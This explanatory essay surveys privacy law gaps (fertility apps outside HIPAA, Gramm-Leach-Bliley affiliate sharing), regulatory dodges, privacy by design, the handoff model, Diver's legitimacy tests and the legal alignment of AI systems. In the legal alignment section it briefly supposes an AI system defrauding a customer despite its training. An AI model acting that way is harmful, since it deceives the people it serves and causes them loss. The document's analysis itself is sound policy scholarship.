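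Fertility apps arguably provide health care, but HIPAA generally doesn't cover them, because they sell directly to consumers and don't carry out the transactions that would bring them under it. Flo, which advertises more than 250 million users, and rivals such as Glow and Ovia collect data on menstrual cycles, body temperature, pregnancy tests, moods and sex drive, and use it to predict ovulation. They mostly have to obey the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) ban on unfair and deceptive practices, which in practice means following their own privacy policies. Ovia's terms once gave the company a permanent right to "utilize and exploit" de-identified data. In 2021 Flo settled an FTC complaint that it had shared health information with companies including Facebook and Google after promising to keep it private. The risk to users grew in 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right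 to abortion, because prosecutors in some states might now use such data.

The FTC has tried to close the gap with a 2009 rule that requires companies to notify people when their health records are breached. It now counts sharing data without the user's permission as a breach, and it has brought cases against the prescription service GoodRx and the maker of another fertility app. One dissenting commissioner called this reading of the rule a "Rube Goldberg interpretation". Nissenbaum and colleagues think that even if it survives in court, notification is a weak remedy compared with HIPAA's protections.

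An exception dodge occurs when a law covers a company but the company's business fits one of the law's exceptions. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, the financial privacy law, applies to anyone significantly engaged in financial activities, so it covers payment apps such as Venmo and Google Pay. Before giving customers' information to an unaffiliated company, a financial institution must generally notify them and let them opt out. It doesn't have to do either when it shares the information with a company under the same ownership.

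That made sense when a bank might want to pass a customer's details to its own insurance arm. But Google Pay is in the same corporate group as Google's search and advertising businesses, so under this law the group can combine what people buy with what they search for and where they go. If these were separate companies, customers would have a right to opt out. The exception gives companies another reason to buy each other. Nissenbaum and colleagues find it hard to identify any sharing in this part of the economy that still triggers the law's requirements.

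"Dodge" is a slightly unfair word for the first case, because a fertility app can fall outside HIPAA without anyone having designed it to. Care moved from the clinic to the phone, but the law's definition, written for clinics, did not change. Wu's programmer looks for a loophole, whereas these companies may have ended up in one without trying. That distinction matters when deciding whom to blame, but it doesn't change the outcome for a woman whose data has gone to an advertiser.

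### Would a general privacy law close the gap?

Nissenbaum and colleagues are not convinced that a law covering every company, modeled on Europe's General Data Protection Regulation or California's Consumer Privacy Act, would solve the problem. California's act exempts entities that the federal financial law covers, so payment apps fall outside it. Where it applies, it mostly lets companies proceed unless consumers object. It also leaves out businesses below a certain size, which gives companies another way to stay outside the law's scope.

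The European law is stricter. It requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and for health data the usual basis is explicit consent. But payment records aren't in its specially protected categories, so a company can also share them on the basis of its "legitimate interests", unless the customer's rights outweigh those interests. Consent is a poor safeguard too, because people can't realistically assess what they are agreeing to and the consequences of sharing health or financial data reach beyond the person who consented.

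Both jurisdictions avoid the fertility-app problem, but with rules specific to health. California extended its medical privacy law to many health apps, and the European law combines a strict default with exceptions for ordinary medical care. So a sectoral law need not have this gap, and a general law can create new gaps through careless exemptions. For example, the Illinois law on fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data exempts institutions covered by the federal financial law. Universities count as financial institutions because they administer student loans, so the Illinois law has not applied to their remote monitoring of exams.

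Nissenbaum and colleagues propose defining a law's reach and its exceptions by activity instead of by type of company or ownership. A health privacy law would then cover anyone who does what health care providers do with health data, and two companies would not gain the right to share data on a customer's purchases just because one had bought the other. Above the sectoral laws, they would prefer a general law requiring information to flow in ways appropriate to its context. Agencies would specify what is appropriate in common situations. Judges would decide the remaining cases by looking at custom, professional ethics and surveys, much as they decide what counts as careless in an accident case.

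This is a standard, so companies would be less certain about what they may do. A small company with a new product might have to wait years for a court to rule. But it is much harder to design a product to get around a standard than to get around a definition. Wu cites the tax scholar David Weisbach, who made a similar case for broad standards against abuse in tax law, where people have long exploited precise definitions.

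### Privacy and safety tools as a way around oversight

Some companies have also argued that using a protective technology means a law doesn't apply to them, or makes a stricter law unnecessary. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) apply Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and changing it to six techniques that AI companies promote as good for privacy, fairness or safety.

Encryption can help a company avoid existing privacy laws. These laws typically apply to information that identifies people, so a company can argue that they don't cover encrypted data. A deal between Google and Mastercard, revealed in 2018, used encryption to match people's online activity with their purchases in physical shops. The method finds where two sets of records overlap without either company showing the other its full list. Google stressed that neither company could see the other's identifiable customer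 information, but the deal still achieved its purpose of showing Google whether its ads had led to sales.

Another technique is federated learning, which trains an AI model on users' own devices and sends back only the resulting adjustments. In 2021, during a consultation on the draft AI Act, Google told European officials that such privacy techniques would make it difficult to show compliance with the draft's rules on training data or to give regulators direct access to the data. Synthetic data, which a computer generates, may also fall outside privacy law if no real person appears in it, and outside copyright if no human made it. Adobe promoted its Firefly image generator as safe from copyright problems, yet up to 14 percent of its training images may have come from another AI model trained on real pictures.

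The other three techniques can influence what law gets made. Companies that release their models openly have asked for exemptions, arguing that openness helps innovation. Google asked for one in the AI Act, and the final text contains one, though it doesn't extend to high-risk systems. Safety evaluations, which test whether a model has dangerous abilities, support voluntary promises to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level. But OpenAI and Anthropic have described the science of these evaluations as "nascent", and Anthropic gave this as a reason for California not to legislate too prescriptively too soon. Yew and Judge see a tension in treating the tests as good enough for companies to rely on but too immature to put into law.

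Some methods of alignment (training a model to behave as people want) use AI systems instead of people to judge the model's answers. Yew and Judge worry that this makes it harder to say who is responsible when something goes wrong. They cite a 1996 paper in which Nissenbaum warned that computing can leave nobody accountable for harm.

The paper's evidence comes mainly from company announcements, responses to official consultations, press reports and other scholars' work. This is good evidence of what companies have argued and what a technique would let them argue, but much weaker evidence of results, because the paper seldom shows a court or regulator accepting the argument. The clearest success is the open-source exemption, though Google was far from the only one that wanted it. The three techniques for changing law also don't quite fit Wu's scheme. An evaluation doesn't change a statute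 by itself; a lobbyist has to cite it to a legislator, and Wu already had a category for lobbying.

Yew and Judge do not say that the techniques fail to protect people, and some clearly do protect them. End-to-end encryption prevents a messaging company from reading its users' messages, and hospitals have used federated learning to work together without pooling patients' records. The science of evaluation may also really have been young in 2024, even if it suited Anthropic to mention it.

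Adnostic leaves the advertising network with no browsing history for a privacy law to regulate. By Yew and Judge's description that could count as avoidance, yet it is what a privacy law is meant to achieve. A regulator can tell the cases apart by asking whether the thing the law was meant to prevent still happens. With Adnostic, the network never receives the profile. With Google and Mastercard, a company still found out how people's online activity related to their shopping, and whether that is harmless depends on how much it could learn about any one person. To judge that, a regulator has to examine the system and sometimes the data, not just a press release. Google said in 2021 that access to data was one of the things it would find difficult to provide.

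## Who should decide which values are built into technology?

According to its announcement, Nissenbaum's 2011 talk would discuss when it is appropriate to move from law to regulation by technology. Her title implies that engineers shouldn't make that decision alone. If people still need law once technology regulates them, public authorities still have to answer for what the technology does, even when a company wrote the code. A regulator presumably also has to examine a system's features, as Nissenbaum told scholars to do in her 2001 paper on embedded values. In their work on regulatory dodges, she and her co-authors would leave the decision about privacy to agencies and judges.

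Other scholars have made more detailed proposals for companies, governments and programmers. Nissenbaum herself later developed the "handoff" model with Deirdre Mulligan of UC Berkeley.

### Privacy by design as a legal duty

"Privacy by design" means building privacy into a product from the start instead of adding it at the end. In December 2010 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission recommended it to American companies. They wanted companies to secure their data, limit what they collect, keep it no longer than they should and make sure it is accurate. They also wanted companies to put particular employees in charge of privacy and assess the risks before launching a product. Rubinstein (2011), in *Regulating Privacy by Design*, an article from the same symposium as Nissenbaum's, complained that the staff never quite explained what a company would have to do. The staff recommended several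 privacy tools in passing, without discussing which ones work best or why.

Rubinstein sorts these tools by their relation to law. "Substitute" tools, such as the Tor network for anonymous browsing, keep companies from collecting personal data, so that legal protection matters less. They are the most demanding for companies, which have to give up data they profit from, and companies rarely build them into their own products. "Complementary" tools accept that companies will collect data and help to carry out privacy law. Most of these are "privacy-friendly", which means that the company has to tell people what it collects and give them some choice and access, but can otherwise continue as before. Far fewer are "privacy-preserving", which means that the company can still use data but has to rebuild its systems around cryptography or similar methods that provably limit what anyone can learn.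 Adnostic has elements of both substitute and complementary tools, since it keeps the user's profile on the user's own computer and uses cryptography for billing.

Rubinstein doubted that companies would do much of this voluntarily. Few consumers understand the risks or the tools, and some don't care. Companies that depend on targeted advertising would lose money by collecting less data, and he found little evidence that privacy technology pays for itself. He therefore wanted regulators to identify practices that companies must avoid, must adopt or should consider. Companies and other interested groups would negotiate the details face to face and try to reach a consensus. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, calls the results "codes of conduct" in its summary of his talk. New privacy legislation would then offer a "safe harbor", a promise of better legal treatment, to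 companies that followed these codes.

This would give companies a large say in which values are built into their products. They know what is feasible, which is a good reason to include them. But if every agreement needs consensus, a company can block anything that would reduce its advertising revenue. The scheme would work best if a strict statute applied whenever the talks failed, because companies would then have a reason to compromise.

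Article 25 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation now requires organizations that control personal data to build in data protection and make it the default. Rubinstein and Good (2020), in *The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)*, note that this can mean either business as usual with some new procedures or a burst of innovation in how systems work. The requirement evidently leaves companies a lot of discretion if nobody specifies what they must build. Rubinstein and Good wanted the innovation, and thought it was already time for companies to adopt the stronger tools.

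Part of the difficulty is that "by design" has several meanings. It can refer to a process or its result, and a company can hold a careful privacy review and still release an intrusive product. It can also refer to the plan for a product or the finished product, and to how the product looks or how it works. The look of a physical object is some guide to its function, since people can see that a curtain is thick enough to hide a room. But an app can display a switch marked "private" and send data to advertisers whether the switch is on or off. Lawmakers need to say which kind of design they mean, because a rule that covers only what users see would miss much of online tracking.

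### When governments choose the design

Public authorities don't necessarily choose better than companies. Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, a law professor who wrote the foreword to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's 2011 symposium issue, argued this in *Saving Governance-By-Design* (2018). They argue that "governance-by-design", the purposeful use of technology to embed values, is becoming a central way of making policy, and that legislatures, agencies and courts are badly equipped for it.

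One problem is that public bodies tend to promote a single value, or at most set one against another. Lessig's wiretapping example, the Digital Telephony Act of 1994, shows how this can happen. A network built for the police to tap may also be easier for criminals and foreign spies to tap, and a debate about police powers can easily neglect that risk. Mulligan and Bamberger mention a later version of the same dispute, over whether the police and intelligence agencies should have access to encrypted data. Framing the dispute as security against privacy leaves out the fact that encryption provides security as well as privacy.

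Mulligan and Bamberger identify three other recurring problems. Technological fixes are often too broad and can't adapt when circumstances change. Regulators often lack technical expertise, and their procedures don't suit the job. Many decisions happen in private, or in a way that makes the design seem inevitable, so the public doesn't notice that anyone has made a political choice. People also rarely have an occasion to discuss whether technology should promote a value at all, which was Nissenbaum's question in 2011.

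They propose four rules:

1. Design with modesty and restraint, so that people can change the arrangement later.
2. Put human and public rights first.
3. Give regulators broad authority as well as technical expertise.
4. Keep policymaking public.

For the telephone network, following the rules would mean hearing from security engineers as well as the police, debating the requirement openly, and avoiding a design that would be hard to undo.

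The first two rules can conflict. A version of Adnostic that let the advertising network switch data collection back on would be more flexible but protect privacy less. Mulligan and Bamberger ask for flexibility only where it is possible, which eases the conflict, but a regulator still has to decide when a right is important enough to justify a rigid design.

In a follow-up on AI, *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2025) consider two current debates. The first is whether regulation should focus on risks or on rights. They think measuring risk works well for harms that are easy to measure but doesn't settle which values are at risk. Relying on rights doesn't settle everything either, because some rights conflict. The second debate is whether AI needs its own regulator. They would rather strengthen the agencies that already know a field and give them shared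 methods for assessing AI. A health agency, for example, would judge a diagnostic system by its effects on patients, with help from technical staff.

Their examples come from the Biden administration, which hired AI specialists into government and told agencies to consult the people whom AI systems affect. Mulligan held senior technology posts in the White House in 2023 and 2024, so she is partly assessing her own administration's work. The article calls the approach durable, but Biden's main executive order on AI was easier to undo than a statute, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

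### What changes when a machine takes over

Mulligan and Nissenbaum widened the symposium organizers' term "handoff" to cover any case where one kind of component takes over a task from another, such as a machine from a person. In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, they argue that the ethics and politics of the whole system can change even when the new component does the same job as the old one.

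A toll road can replace its collectors with cameras that read license plates. The toll stays the same, but the operator now has a record of who traveled where, and a driver who is short of change can no longer plead with a collector. Finding such effects requires asking how the new component does its job, as well as whether it works, and what everyone else in the system can do, know or be blamed for afterwards.

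In *Through the Handoff Lens*, Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2019) apply the model to self-driving cars. They look at three types that companies and researchers have described: fully driverless cars, cars that assist a human driver, and connected cars. Each can get a person to work, but they affect that person's privacy, autonomy and responsibility differently.

In an ordinary car, the driver chooses the speed and the route, and answers to the police for both. In a fully driverless car, the person gives a destination, and the company's software chooses the route and drives. The man who has drunk three glasses of wine can therefore get his wife to hospital without driving. But he can't decide to break the speed limit on the way, and if the car hits someone, it makes little sense to blame him. Since the company controls the car, it ought to be responsible for what the car does, though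 only the law can ensure that it is.

The company also has to make choices that drivers used to make for themselves. As Issues in Science and Technology's *How Driverless Cars Think* points out, a developer can build a car that always drives as safely as possible or one that always obeys the law, but not one that always does both, because keeping to the speed limit may be dangerous when all the other cars are speeding. The technology doesn't determine which value should take priority. Since a developer makes this choice for every car it sells, rather than for a single trip as a driver does, there is a good reason for a public authority to make the choice, or at least to know about it.

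A car that assists the driver seems to change less, because a person is still behind the wheel. The software may do most of the driving while the person watches and takes over in an emergency. This can be bad for the driver, who may be blamed for a crash after having only a second or two to prevent it. The manufacturer might also install a camera to check that the driver is paying attention, which would reduce the driver's privacy.

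If connected cars exchange data with each other and with roadside equipment, whoever runs the network might be able to slow them down, reroute them or record where they go. A city might use this power to reduce traffic jams, and a company might use it to collect data it can sell.

Goldenfein and colleagues argue that much depends on the interface, meaning the controls and information that the car gives the person inside. An override button, for example, returns some power to the passenger, and perhaps some of the blame. Their paper examines visions of future transport instead of measuring what happened to actual passengers, so a legislature can't use it to decide which type of car is best. But it does offer questions for the legislature to ask before accepting that a new system simply does the same job as the old one.

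Transparency and public participation, the usual advice for government algorithms, do not fully settle who should decide. Mulligan, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) used the handoff model to study how the US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy, a technique that adds random error to published statistics to protect the privacy of the people they describe. They argue that a new technology changes the social and political setting in which people participate, and that efforts at accountability have to allow for this. For instance, even if the Bureau published all its code, a mayor might not know whether the town's population figure was accurate enough for planning a school.

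### Tests for legitimate code

Laurence Diver, a legal scholar and former web developer, would judge the code itself before its release. In *Digisprudence*, Diver (2022) argues that companies that shape citizens' behavior through software should meet minimum standards of legitimacy, as legislatures do. He borrows from the legal theorists Lon Fuller, who held that rules must have certain formal qualities, such as being public and possible to obey, and Luc Wintgens, who held that lawmakers must justify the limits they place on freedom.

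Diver's criteria address the features that make code a troubling kind of rule. The table applies them to the car that won't start when it detects alcohol.

| Feature of code | Diver's criterion | What it could mean for the car |
|---|---|---|
| It applies rules rigidly | Choice | The driver can override it in an emergency |
| It is opaque | Transparency of provenance, purpose and operation | The driver can find out who set the limit, why, and how the sensor works |
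| It acts immediately | Delay | The car gives a warning and some time before it refuses |
| It is hard to change | Oversight | Somebody can inspect the sensor and correct a bad setting |

An overarching criterion is that people should be able to contest how a technology treats them. A driver who thinks a sensor was wrong should be able to challenge its reading, and a court should be able to examine the evidence.

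Diver says flatly that nobody should release code that isn't legitimate. That seems too strong if every product has to meet every criterion to the same degree. An automatic brake would be useless if it waited for the driver to respond, so the "delay" criterion can hardly apply to it. The criteria are also formal, applying whatever the code is for, which makes them more useful for exposing hidden or unaccountable rules than for choosing between values. A car could satisfy all of them and still have a foolish alcohol limit, just as a parliament can pass a foolish law by the correct procedure.

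Diver also wants to build these standards into the tools that programmers use, including programming languages and the software they write code in. This could help a small company without a legal department. But the toolmakers would then have considerable power over everybody else's software, so they would need some oversight too.

### AI systems that follow the law

Developers of AI systems face a broader version of the problem, because a general-purpose system can do many things. Companies now write long documents describing how their systems should behave, usually with little public input. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose drawing on law instead of relying so heavily on the companies' own principles. For example, a system that markets a product would avoid fraudulent claims, whether or not the law of fraud applies to AI systems. Developers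 could also borrow judges' methods for interpreting unclear rules, and legal structures such as the limits on what an employee may do on an employer's behalf.

Their main reason is legitimacy. In a democracy, people can lobby legislators, comment on proposed regulations and serve on juries, but they have no comparable way to influence a company's instructions to its AI system. Officials and courts often have to give reasons for their decisions. Legal institutions also have long experience with conflicts between values, and court cases show how a rule applies to actual disputes. An instruction to "uphold fairness" is hard to apply without similar examples.

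Even if a system follows the law, someone has to decide which country's law applies, which areas of law to include and how to interpret them. For example, a user in one country might ask a system on a server in another to do something that affects a person in a third. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should determine the jurisdiction. In practice developers will make many of these choices unless a public authority does. The argument from legitimacy is also much weaker outside democracies, where obeying the law may mean helping a government censor its critics.

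Kolt and colleagues say that legal alignment can't replace regulation. Legal alignment shapes how an AI system behaves, while regulation places duties on the people and companies that build or use it. AI systems don't currently have legal duties, so if one defrauds a customer despite its training, the customer needs a person or company to sue. Legal alignment isn't mainly about deciding who pays for harm. Regulation could also give researchers the access they need to test whether systems follow the law.

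They call legal alignment a "lower bound", since an AI system can obey the law and still do harm. This can happen when a company dodges regulation. A fertility app, for example, could run on an AI system that complied perfectly with HIPAA and still sent users' data to advertisers, because HIPAA doesn't cover most such apps. The system's compliance would help those users only if the law changed.

The legal alignment paper's view that technology and law depend on each other fits Nissenbaum's title, but the paper doesn't build on her work to define legal alignment or to argue from the legitimacy of law. Its background covers early research on internet law, citing Reidenberg, Lessig, Wu and Zittrain. Zittrain, who warned in 2008 about perfect enforcement, is one of the paper's seventeen authors.
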